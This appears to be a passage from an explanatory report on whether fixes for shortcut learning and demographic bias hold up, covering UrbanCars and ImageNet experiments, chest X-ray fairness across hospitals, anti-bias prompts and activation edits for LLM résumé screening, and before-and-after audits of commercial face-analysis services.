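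Repairs that try to infer the shortcut from a briefly trained network fail because of this shift. One such repair, EIIL, left a background gap of 4.2 points and an object gap of 24.7 points when it learned from the network after one pass. After two passes, the background gap was 21.5 points and the object gap was 6.8.

### New reliance or old reliance uncovered

The object gap can grow because a repair makes the network rely more on the object, which is how Li and colleagues describe these results, or because the background used to hide the network's existing reliance on the object. The table shows each network's accuracy on all four combinations of cues, calculated from the published gaps, for the repairs that had only background labels. Its last column gives the average drop in accuracy from a misleading object, with helpful and misleading backgrounds counted equally.

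| Training | Both cues help | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead | Average loss from object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 83.2% | 86.5% | 29.3% | 33.4 |
| Group DRO | 97.8% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% | 40.5 |
| Separate classifiers | 96.1% | 96.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% | 27.9 |
| Subsampling | 94.5% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% | 37.7 |
| Last-layer retraining | 98.8% | 87.6% | 83.8% | 38.5% | 32.0 |

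After subsampling, the network ignored the background, so its accuracy with a misleading object was about 56% on either kind of background. This was 30 points lower than before on backgrounds that had been helping and 27 points higher on those that had been misleading. The average accuracy lost to a misleading object rose by only 4 points. With separate classifiers, the average loss fell, although the object gap had more than doubled. These averages measure reliance only roughly, since a cue can't add much when accuracy is already near 100%, but they suggest that most of the reliance on the object was there before the repair.

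Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives this effect in a simplified linear model. The model gives each cue a strength, which for one that agrees with the label in a share ρ of the training data is ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)), or about 2.9 at 95% agreement. The classifier gets an image right if

strength of the real feature + strengths of helpful cues − strengths of misleading cues > 0

A repair removes one cue from this sum and leaves the other strengths unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car has a strength of 1.5, the background 3 and the object 2. If only the object points to the wrong answer, the sum is 1.5 + 3 − 2 = 2.5, and the model answers correctly. Removing the background changes the sum to 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the answer becomes wrong. If the background and the object both point to the wrong answer, the same repair raises the sum from −3.5 to −0.5, and the answer is still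 wrong. Alavi proves that in this model a repair that covers more cues never lowers accuracy on the worst group, although it can lower accuracy on other groups.

Experiments with deep networks mostly followed the same pattern. Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto land and water scenes and added a watermark as a second cue. Neutralising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark misled, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. Neutralising both cues raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In another experiment, Alavi planted eight cues for a network that told cats from dogs, then neutralised four. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on pictures where only the other cues misled. Alavi is the sole author and used AI tools for much of the theory, proofs and experiments, so the work needs independent checking. The UrbanCars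 figures, from a different team, are consistent with Alavi's results.

The eight-cue experiment also showed a weakness in a common audit test, which counts how often changing a cue changes the network's answer. Changing one cue rarely did so, because the other seven outweighed it, and the test found nothing in three of five runs. Measuring how far the network's score moved revealed all eight cues. An auditor who pastes a hospital tag onto an X-ray should therefore record the change in the predicted probability as well as whether the diagnosis changes.

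### The watermark on the cartons

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut that nobody had planted. Many ImageNet training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark, often the name of a carton factory, but none of the carton photographs in the validation set do. When the team added a similar watermark to every validation photograph, a standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across a range of models, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points. CLIP models were also affected, though less, and the team found watermarked cartons in one of the web collections used to train them.

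The team then retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with altered watermarks, textures or backgrounds. They also tested their own method, the last-layer ensemble, which trains a separate last layer on each kind of altered image. Another trained component predicts which alteration a new image most resembles and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. The table gives the results in percentage points, and lower is better in every column.

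| Repair | Accuracy lost when a watermark appears | Accuracy gained on cartons | Accuracy lost when textures change | Accuracy lost when backgrounds change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Altered watermarks | 5.8 | 14 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Altered textures | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Altered backgrounds | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| Last-layer ensemble | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

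Each single repair reduced the bias it targeted and made at least one other slightly worse. Li and colleagues count any increase as amplification, but many of the increases are tiny. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so the rise from 30 to 36 on cartons is a difference of three photographs. The evidence for a trade-off between shortcuts is much stronger in UrbanCars, where the two cues were equally predictive and the gaps grew by tens of points.

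### Repairs that cover several cues at once

The last-layer ensemble also worked on UrbanCars, where it left gaps of 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points and kept accuracy on the ordinary mix at 96.7%. It needs no labels for individual pictures, but someone must know which kinds of shortcut to alter.

Ghitu and colleagues accept that repairing some shortcuts can increase reliance on others, but argue that the trouble arises mainly when people identify and mark the shortcuts. They believe their own penalty would handle several shortcuts together if failure rates at that stage were low. They do not test this claim directly, but the UrbanCars results support it, since the worst trade-offs appeared when a repair had labels for only one cue. An auditor still has to find the shortcuts, however, so the detection rate remains a problem. Marking too much is also harmful. Performance fell more when Ghitu and colleagues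 enlarged the masks to overlap the real features than with any other masking error they tried.

One way to reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts without naming them is to start from clean examples. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) trains a "teacher" network on a small set of images that contain no planted shortcut. A "student" network then learns from the large, biased set, with a penalty whenever its predictions differ from the teacher's, both at the output and at intermediate layers. In a test on collapsed lungs, the planted shortcut was a small square that matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. With ordinary training, the share of sick patients the network detected differed by 91 percentage points between images where the square matched the diagnosis and images where it didn't.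 With the teacher, the difference was 9 points. When the shortcut was faint noise spread over the whole image, the teacher helped less, reducing the difference from 94 points to 37.

A teacher trained only on images without shortcuts should in principle counter several shortcuts at once. Boland and colleagues also designed training sets with two planted shortcuts, each tied to a different class, so that a network could switch from one to the other. But the method depends on the person who selects the clean images, who can exclude visible squares, hospital tags and chest drains but is unlikely to notice compression traces.

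Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared rebalancing with methods that try to separate the disease from the shortcut inside the network. In one task, they selected X-rays so that the patient's sex predicted whether there was fluid around the lungs in 95% of the training images, then reversed the correlation in a test set. The table shows the AUROC for detecting fluid on that test set and how often a second classifier could recover the patient's sex from the features used to diagnose fluid, where guessing would be right half the time.

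| Method | AUROC with the correlation reversed | Sex recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 85% |
| Training against a network that predicts sex | 0.64 | 69% |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 67% |
| Rebalancing and separation | 0.85 | 54% |

Models repaired by rebalancing and by training against a second network retained about the same amount of information about sex, but the quality of their diagnoses differed greatly. Removing more of this information after rebalancing hardly improved the diagnoses. On retinal scans where the shortcut was an artificial image filter, the same step raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98. Each dataset in the study had only one selected shortcut, so good scores don't show that the repairs left reliance on other features unchanged.

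### Retraining only the last layer

In 2023, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues reported that a network that relies on a shortcut has often learned the real feature as well. If so, the developer can leave most of the network alone. The repair has three steps:

1. Freeze every layer except the last.
2. Run a small set of images through the frozen layers, with the cue and the label balanced, and record the features that come out.
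3. Fit a new linear classifier to those features.

In Alavi's runs on a standard set of bird photographs, this raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 74.1% to 92.2%. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 44.8% to 89.9% on portraits classified by hair colour, where gender was the shortcut.

Retraining only the last layer fails when the frozen layers lack the real feature. Alavi tested this repair on two networks, using edited images. The network for watermarked bird photographs had been pretrained on ImageNet, and its worst-group accuracy reached 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. The cat-versus-dog network was trained from scratch on pictures with four strong shortcuts, and it reached 19.0%, compared with 71.3% after full retraining. A poor result from last-layer retraining therefore suggests that the classifier never learned enough about the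 disease itself.

The choice of images for retraining may also matter. With labels for both cues in UrbanCars, Li and colleagues got only 44.5% accuracy on pictures where both cues misled, while Alavi reports 86.9% on the worst group for the same method. The difference could arise if the two studies retrained on different sets, because only 0.25% of the training pictures have two misleading cues, whereas the validation set is balanced.

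The frozen layers still encode the other spurious features, and the new last layer will give weight to any of them that still predicts the label in the retraining images.

### Biases that survive a better score

Repairing a language model can remove the form of a bias that a test measures but leave another form in place. Word embeddings are an early example. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed finding a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and subtracting it from words that should be neutral, using the erasure formula given above. Afterwards, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", so comparing those similarities shows no bias.

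Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that much of the gender bias remained in word embeddings after the repair. Words with the same stereotype were still close together, such as "nurse", "receptionist" and "caregiver". A simple classifier could also learn to separate the words that had leaned male from those that had leaned female. An application could still use these groupings, although the result alone doesn't show that any did. The test had measured the same direction that the repair removed, so passing it was little evidence about the rest of the embedding.

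In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported a similar split in language models, including GPT-4. When asked openly about Black people, models trained on human feedback tended to answer with favourable adjectives. The researchers also gave models texts with the same meaning in African American English or in standard English, without mentioning race. The models linked speakers of the dialect with unfavourable adjectives and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal cases, they were also more likely to convict those speakers and sentence them to death. Training on human feedback had improved the open answers without removing the prejudice against the dialect.

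Those models are now old, so the result is weaker evidence about current products than about how a repair can mislead. The 2026 hiring study found that training can still reduce some biases and worsen others. A company that checked only gender and race after such training could have missed the harm to disabled applicants.

### Repairs that a machine proposes

Developers can now automate much of this work. In a system that Alavi calls MD-PEEL, AI models compare the images that a classifier gets wrong with those it gets right most confidently, and suggest what differs. The system edits the suspected features, checks whether each edit preserves the object, and tests whether the edits change the classifier's score. It then retrains the classifier on the edited images and searches again.

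On UrbanCars, the system named both planted cues. Using exact edits supplied with the benchmark, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 20.0% to 94.1%, with no sign of a trade-off between the cues. Accuracy was 72.0% when it had to generate the edits itself. On the portraits, it did no better than ordinary training. The generated edits rarely damaged the object, but where Alavi could check them, only 14% to 43% of the accepted ones had changed the background.

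Faulty edits can make a network rely more on the shortcuts that remain. In the bird experiment, Alavi neutralised the background but not the watermark, and replaced some birds with birds of the other class while keeping the original label. When 5% of the edits had this fault, accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. The faulty edits made the bird a less reliable clue to the label, so the network relied more on the watermark. When both the background and the watermark were neutralised, the network tolerated more faulty edits, because it had no planted shortcut left to use.

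### How a repair changes the estimate of other flaws

The auditor should lower her estimate of other flaws if a repair removes the cause they share with the original bias. Equalising the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals means that recognising the hospital no longer helps the model predict pneumonia, so she can expect it to rely less on scanner type and positioning as well as on the tag. She should confirm this for a few features that the developer did not know she would test.

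Painting out the tag leaves the reward for relying on the scanner in place. The classifier will pass a test for the tag, but that result gives the auditor no reason to think reliance on the scanner is less likely. Errors may even increase among patients whose scanner type is misleading, because the tag no longer corrects for it.

Her estimate should rise if the repair weakened what the classifier knows about the disease. A drop in accuracy on ordinary images is a warning sign of this. When Li and colleagues subsampled UrbanCars to balance both cues, they could keep only about 1% of the training images, and accuracy on the ordinary mix of images fell from 97.6% to 71.1%. The gaps between groups were small mainly because the network had become worse overall.

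A second audit may find more flaws because the repair has uncovered them. In one of Alavi's runs, the automated search detected the watermark only after the background had lost its influence. For the same reason, a clean result is more informative after the repair. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the classifier relies on scanner type, and that a test would detect this 30% of the time while the tag masks it and 70% of the time after the repair. If the test never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the probability to 32% before the repair and to 17% after it.

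The auditor needs both the old classifier and the repaired one to tell whether the repair exposed a flaw or created it. She should test both on the same X-rays, once with a tag that suggests the right diagnosis and once with a tag that suggests the wrong one. If scanner type already changed the old classifier's predictions when the tag was misleading, the repair did not create the flaw.

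## Whether a repair holds in new settings

Developers usually test a repaired model on the same kind of data as before. A model that passes no longer shows the bias on that data, but it may still show it at a hospital with different patients and scanners, or when an employer words its instructions differently. Researchers have studied whether repairs hold under such changes in models that read chest X-rays and in language models that screen job applicants.

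### Encoding and fairness gaps in chest X-rays

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a set of 357,167 X-rays from Boston. The networks covered four diagnostic tasks, four patient attributes (age, sex, race, and sex and race combined) and six training methods, with 12 random settings and three random seeds for each combination. One method was ordinary training, and the other five were possible repairs. Two of the repairs reweighted the patient groups, and two trained the network against a second one built to recognise a patient's group. The fifth averaged the network's weights during training, a general technique for improving robustness.

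The networks had to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or the absence of any abnormality. The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in how often a network missed disease. With ordinary training, the gap between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 reached 30 percentage points.

The team also trained a probe on each network's features to measure how strongly they encoded the attribute. Networks that encoded it more strongly had larger fairness gaps in the five combinations for which the paper gives figures.

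| Task | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| No abnormality | Age | 0.82 |
| No abnormality | Sex and race | 0.81 |
| Enlarged heart | Age | 0.81 |
| Fluid around the lungs | Race | 0.71 |
| Collapsed lung | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations don't prove that the networks relied on the attributes. The networks were trained with different settings, and a setting could affect both the encoding and the gap. Askari and Golnari (2026) offer more direct evidence in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*. They erased the linear traces of sex, race and age from the features of pretrained models, and the gap between age groups in missed disease shrank. The encoded information therefore probably contributed to the age gap. But they fitted the erasure to all the patients, including those in the test set, so the result doesn't show how well the erasure would work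 on new patients.

After the erasure, an attacker could tell as easily as before whether a given patient's X-ray had been in the training data. This privacy risk depended mainly on the size of the classifier added to the pretrained model and how long it had trained, and was almost unrelated to how strongly the features encoded a patient's demographics.

### What the repairs cost in calibration

The repairs worked on new images from Boston. With ordinary training, the rate of missed cases of enlarged heart differed by 20 points between the oldest and youngest patients. Group DRO and training against a second network could close this gap while keeping AUROC similar.

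The repaired networks did worse on calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual frequencies. If a network is well calibrated, about 30% of the patients it gives a 30% risk have the disease. On the "no abnormality" task, networks with smaller fairness gaps tended to have larger differences in calibration error between groups. The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race combined.

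Some conflict between measures of fairness is unavoidable when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose that 40% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have a disease, and that a repaired classifier flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy in both groups. Its error rates are equal, but a flagged older patient is more likely to be sick than a flagged younger one. The table gives the results for 1,000 patients in each group.

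| Group | Sick and flagged | Healthy and flagged | Share of flagged patients who are sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 320 | 60 | 84% |
| Younger | 80 | 90 | 47% |

A doctor who treated every flagged patient would be wrong about more than half of the younger ones. A retest that compared only error rates would not reveal this.

### From Boston to other hospitals

Yang and colleagues then tested the Boston networks on five other collections, two from Maryland and one each from California, Spain and Vietnam. The patients differed considerably. The Boston collection had no images of anyone under 18, while 22% of the images from Vietnam were of children. Collapsed lungs appeared on 3.4% of the Boston images, 0.3% of the Spanish ones and 28.4% of those in one Maryland collection.

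As the accuracy-on-the-line pattern predicts, networks with a higher AUROC in Boston also had a higher AUROC elsewhere. Fairness was much less consistent. For each of the 16 combinations of task and attribute, the team calculated the correlation between networks' fairness in Boston and their fairness elsewhere. It was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, so a network that was fair in Boston was almost certain to be one of the fairer ones elsewhere. For collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so the fairest networks in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three more were positive but below 0.5. Only the Boston and California collections record race, so the results for race come from a single outside collection.

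The team's earlier preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), reports the same correlations. Its methods section lists 15 random settings per training method, but the total of 3,456 networks works out to 12, the number in the journal version. The journal version also adds a test on images balanced for disease rates and patient attributes. Some fairness gaps shrank in that test, but significant ones remained, so differences in disease rates could not explain all the gaps.

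### How a new gap appears

A fairness gap can change only if the error rates of the two groups change by different amounts:

gap at the new site = gap at home + (change in group A's error rate) − (change in group B's error rate)

Yang and colleagues applied this to an ordinarily trained network moved in the other direction, from California to Boston. In California, the rates at which it wrongly declared sick women and sick men healthy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points.

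Retesting a repaired model in its original setting measures the gap between women's and men's error rates only in that setting. Even if the repair reduces this gap to zero there, women's error rate may still change more than men's with a new scanner or a different mix of diseases.

Doctors at the new hospital probably wouldn't notice the cause by looking at the images. In *Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024), three radiologists tried to identify patients' race from 480 X-rays and did barely better than chance. A probe of an X-ray model's features identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78. The hospital would need to compare error rates between groups to find a new fairness gap.

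### Choosing the network that encodes least

A developer with data from only one hospital still has to choose a network. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making that choice across 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute. For each rule, they measured how much larger the fairness gap was than with the best possible choice. On average, choosing the network whose features revealed least about the attribute gave fairer results than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, DANN, one of the two that train against a second network, gave the fairest results.

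One possible reason is that a repair can equalise error rates while the network still uses age. Using age may raise some errors and lower others, and these effects may cancel out among Boston's patients but not elsewhere. This is less likely to happen if the features contain little information about age. Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their published p-values, one of them about 10⁻⁹⁴, overstate the certainty of the comparison. The test they used cannot give a value that small for two sets of 42 results, so they probably applied it to the 1,000 random resamples they drew from those results.

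Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, argue that removing demographic information is neither desirable nor sufficient for fairness. They distinguish two goals:

- Marginal invariance means that a model's features have the same distribution in every group.
- Class-conditional invariance means that the features have the same distribution among the sick patients of every group, and the same distribution among the healthy ones.

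Under marginal invariance, a classifier must flag the same share of each group, however common the disease is in each. This forces it to make errors:

error rate in group A + error rate in group B ≥ |disease rate in A − disease rate in B|

With disease rates of 40% and 10%, the two error rates must add up to at least 30 percentage points. Parikh and colleagues tested both goals on several standard datasets. The table gives the gap in error rates between groups for three of them.

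| Dataset | Ordinary training | Marginal invariance | Class-conditional invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Dutch | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Communities & Crime | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Marginal invariance widened the gap every time and lowered the AUROC by 0.10 to 0.19. Class-conditional invariance narrowed the gap on two datasets but widened it on the third.

Parikh and colleagues also prove that class-conditional invariance survives a change in disease rates, provided that the sick and healthy patients in each group look the same as before. Suppose that 20% of both older and younger patients at the original hospital have the disease, and that the classifier again flags 80% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, so it flags 24% of each group. At a new hospital, where 40% of older patients and 10% of younger ones have the disease, it flags 38% of the older patients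 and 17% of the younger ones, but its error rates among the sick and among the healthy are still the same for both age groups. A repair designed only to equalise the share of patients flagged in each group would no longer do so at the new hospital.

This seems to conflict with the success of DANN, which aims for marginal invariance. Yang and colleagues also tried a class-conditional version, which, given the proof, one might expect to transfer better. But the proof assumes that only the disease rates change, and the images also differed between the hospitals. DANN may also have removed only part of the information. Parikh and colleagues found that most well-known methods fail to remove it accurately, and suspect that this failure explains the benefits reported in earlier studies. Yang and colleagues also considered only networks whose AUROC was close to that of the best ordinary one, which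 would have excluded any that lost too much information about the disease.

Other repair studies from 2026 give less evidence about new hospitals. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares its method with six others on 34,809 test images from the California collection. Müller and Berens's reversed test set is harder than a random split, but its X-rays came from the same collection as the training images, so it could not show how well a repair would work with another hospital's equipment and labels.

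### Anti-bias instructions in hiring

An employer that uses a language model can try a much simpler repair by telling the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four such instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a long statement of fairness principles. They used 111 real résumés from IT workers and changed only the details that suggested a candidate's race and gender, such as name and pronouns. The models then decided whether to recommend each candidate for an interview.

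In a simple test that gave the models little information beyond the résumé, they showed almost no bias. Karvonen and Marks then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. The table shows the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates in percentage points, calculated from the published rates and averaged over the four instructions. A positive number means the rate was higher for Black candidates. The last column shows the gap after a second repair, an edit to the model's activations.

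| Model | Simple test | With details about Meta | With details and the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, favoured Black candidates by 6.6 to 8.9 points once they had the details about Meta. They also tended to favour women over men, usually by less. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language from Meta's careers page was responsible, but when they deleted it, the commercial models' bias stayed about the same size.

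Small changes to the task made the bias disappear and return. When the commercial models had to give reasons before deciding, Karvonen and Marks found no measurable racial bias, although GPT-4o still favoured Black candidates by an average of 3.8 points. When the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the gaps rose to between 4.6 and 7.8 points. Both tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Claude 4 Sonnet, which had rejected nearly everyone under the top-10% rule.

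Reading the models' reasons would not have exposed the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but never mentioned either in its reasoning. In one case, it accepted a Black woman and rejected a White man with the same résumé, and gave plausible professional reasons for both decisions.

### Editing the model instead

The second repair changes how the model represents candidates. Karvonen and Marks calculated the average difference between a model's activations for White and Black people, and did the same for men and women. Each difference gives a direction *u*. They also found the midpoint *b* between the two groups along that direction. At every layer, they then changed each activation *v* to

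*v*′ = *v* − Σ ((*v* · *u*) − *b*)*u*

where the sum covers race and gender. Simple erasure sets the component along *u* to zero, while this edit sets it to the midpoint for every candidate. In early trials, setting it to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

The researchers had calculated the directions from invented scenarios about hiring, credit and similar decisions, so success on real résumés was already some evidence that the edit transfers. The edit also still worked with a description of General Motors combined with the top-10% rule. In another test, the résumés had no names but listed membership of the alumni network of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or of Georgetown or Emory, whose students are mostly White. Before the edit, Mistral Small and Gemma-3 12B each favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points. After it,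 they favoured candidates from the other two by 1.0 and 2.1 points, respectively.

Karvonen and Marks's claim that the edit always reduced bias to below 2.5% is true only of averages over the four instructions. The edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points with one instruction and men by 3.2 with another, and these gaps largely cancel in the average. Some of this variation may be chance, since 5.4 points is a difference of 12 decisions out of 222, but an employer would use a single instruction and get the result for that instruction rather than the average.

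The edit also changed how many people the models accepted. With the details about Meta, Gemma-3 12B accepted 53.5% of candidates before the edit and 67.0% after it. Correcting the bias, which Karvonen and Marks give as the main cause of such changes, can't fully explain this increase, because the rate rose well above the original rate for either group. With the first instruction, for example, acceptance rose from 43% to 72% for White candidates and from 56% to 73% for Black candidates. An employer that compared only the two groups would have missed this change. The same model lost 3.7 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the other three lost at most 1.1.

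Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on only four models, all with downloadable weights because the edit requires access to a model's activations. They considered only Black and White men and women applying for IT jobs, and most of their prompts contained no detailed job description. The edit has no direction for disability, so there is no reason to expect it to remove the penalty that the 2026 hiring study found for disabled applicants.

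They also explored whether sparse features could predict which models would become biased. Models seemed to show more bias later if more of the features that most affected the decision were related to race or gender. But the study had few models and many ways of analysing them, and attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

### Newer models and other job markets

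A repair may also fail when the employer switches to a newer model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released over three years, each on 24,024 pairs of applications, and found that the direction of hiring bias had reversed between generations. A rule that added points for Black candidates to offset an older model's bias could therefore make a newer model's bias worse. Only one of the 14 models favoured names that suggest a White candidate, and it also favoured men's names. Models that favoured Black candidates tended to favour women too, so finding one of these biases is a good reason to test for the other.

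The direction of a bias may also depend on the task. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, reviews several earlier experiments in which most models favoured women, and discusses one opposite result. It suggests that the framing of the task and gendered language in job descriptions may affect which sex a model favours.

### How far a passed retest extends

If an employer tests an anti-bias instruction with the exact prompt, model and kind of résumé it will use, passing the test is good evidence that the instruction works in that setting. It is weak evidence that the instruction works with any other prompt, because the model's representation of race and gender is still in place. Adding the company's name, locations and culture description to the prompt was enough to change how the model used that representation.

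The edit acts on that representation directly, so the employer has more reason to expect it to work with a new company description or an indirect clue such as a college. The employer should still test each new setting, because the remaining gaps varied with the instruction. This reasoning doesn't apply to attributes that the edit left out, and a new model would need new directions.

A hospital considering the X-ray classifier should ask how the repair closed the fairness gap. If the developer only adjusted the classifier until men and women had equal error rates in Boston, the result may depend on Boston's patients and scanners. A probe that finds little trace of sex in the features is a better sign, as long as the classifier still detects the disease well. Neither result shows how much each group's error rate will change at the new hospital, so the hospital should measure both rates on its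 own patients before relying on the classifier. Yang and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Food and Drug Administration did not require such outside testing of medical AI and relied on the developer's assessment.

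## What happened when deployed products were audited and patched

Companies have also repaired products already on the market, and outsiders tested some of them before and after the repair. These cases show how much a repair fixes when the company chooses it, often under public pressure. Most began with outcome testing, which compares a product's results across groups of people or search queries without examining how the product produces them.

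### Gender Shades and its re-audit

In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial services, sold by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, that label a face in a photograph as male or female. The test set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, contained photographs of members of parliament, almost half of them women and almost half people with darker skin. Overall, the services were right on 87.9% to 93.7% of the photographs, according to Biometric Update's *New facial biometric bias study from Buolamwini fans flames of controversy*. On darker-skinned women, IBM's and Megvii's services were right only about 65% of the time. The study, known as Gender Shades, showed which groups the services mislabeled more often but not which facial features they relied on.

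Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published them two months later. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table gives the difference in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups that each service handled worst and best. In 2018, these were always darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, respectively.

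| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Their error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, and no group did worse. Statements from IBM and Microsoft suggest that they used more varied training data, but the details are not public.

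The companies did not have the benchmark's images during this period, so it is less likely that they had merely tuned their services to pass. But the published study described the benchmark well enough for others to rebuild it, and IBM tested its new service on a replica. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. The main difference was that IBM counted only the answers its service gave with more than 99% confidence. A company's own retest can therefore show about a fifth of the error rate that an outsider finds, even if every figure it reports is accurate.

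Amazon and Kairos had gaps about as large as the other companies' gaps had been a year earlier, which suggests that the publicity prompted the repairs. This evidence is limited because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and they may have been improving too.

Amazon objected that the retest had not used the latest version of its service. It also argued, according to Biometric Update, that facial analysis results don't show how accurately a service recognises a particular person. The second objection applies equally to the good results. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms, covering most of the industry, on verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for White ones, depending on the algorithm. NIST did not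 compare products before and after a repair, so its results don't show whether the 2018 updates had helped with verification. However, large gaps remained in much of the industry.

### Gaps on other tasks

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports a more direct test of how far the repairs extended, run in October 2019 on three services and five tasks. The test used 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities, with 20 people in each of four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. By then, Microsoft and Amazon had both updated their services after public audits of gender classification. The third company, Clarifai, had not been publicly audited. The table shows the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups, in percentage points.

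| Task | Microsoft | Amazon | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying gender | 0.25 | 0.50 | 19.10 |
| Naming the celebrity | 3.90 | 6.71 | 10.50 |
| Detecting a smile | 8.02 | 9.75 | 3.00 |
| Estimating age | 29.47 | 29.10 | 11.21 |
| Finding the face in the picture | 4.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The fixes to gender classification also worked for people outside the original benchmark. Microsoft's overall accuracy was 99.94%, or one error in 1,600 photographs. This is better evidence than a second test on the parliamentarians in that benchmark, but the companies also offered tools that recognise celebrities, so their services may have been trained on some of these faces.

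The same two services had gaps of 29 points on age, where an answer within eight years counted as right, and they did worst on darker-skinned women. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test. The figures fit this explanation, but nobody had measured the age gap before the repairs, so it may once have been larger.

The gender gap was also a poor guide to the other gaps. Clarifai had by far the largest gap on gender but the smallest on age, although its overall accuracy on age (55%) was close to Amazon's (58%). It also had the smallest gap on smiles, but its overall accuracy there (56%) was so close to guessing that no group could do much better than another. Clarifai again had the largest gap only in naming celebrities. Three products are too few to establish a pattern.

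None of these tests covered people who fit neither of the two gender labels, or whose appearance had changed, so a company could close every gap in the table and still have a product that works badly for them. Raji and colleagues mention transgender Uber drivers who could not start work because a face-analysis system had locked them out of their accounts.

### A search for "CEO"

In 2015, researchers at the University of Washington ran another outcome test, comparing Google's image results for 45 occupations with employment statistics. Women made up 11% of the top 100 results for "CEO" but 27% of chief executives in the United States (Langston, 2015, *Who's a CEO?*). The study drew wide attention. Google's results for "CEO" later changed, and according to the University of Washington, the proportions of women and men came to match the current statistics.

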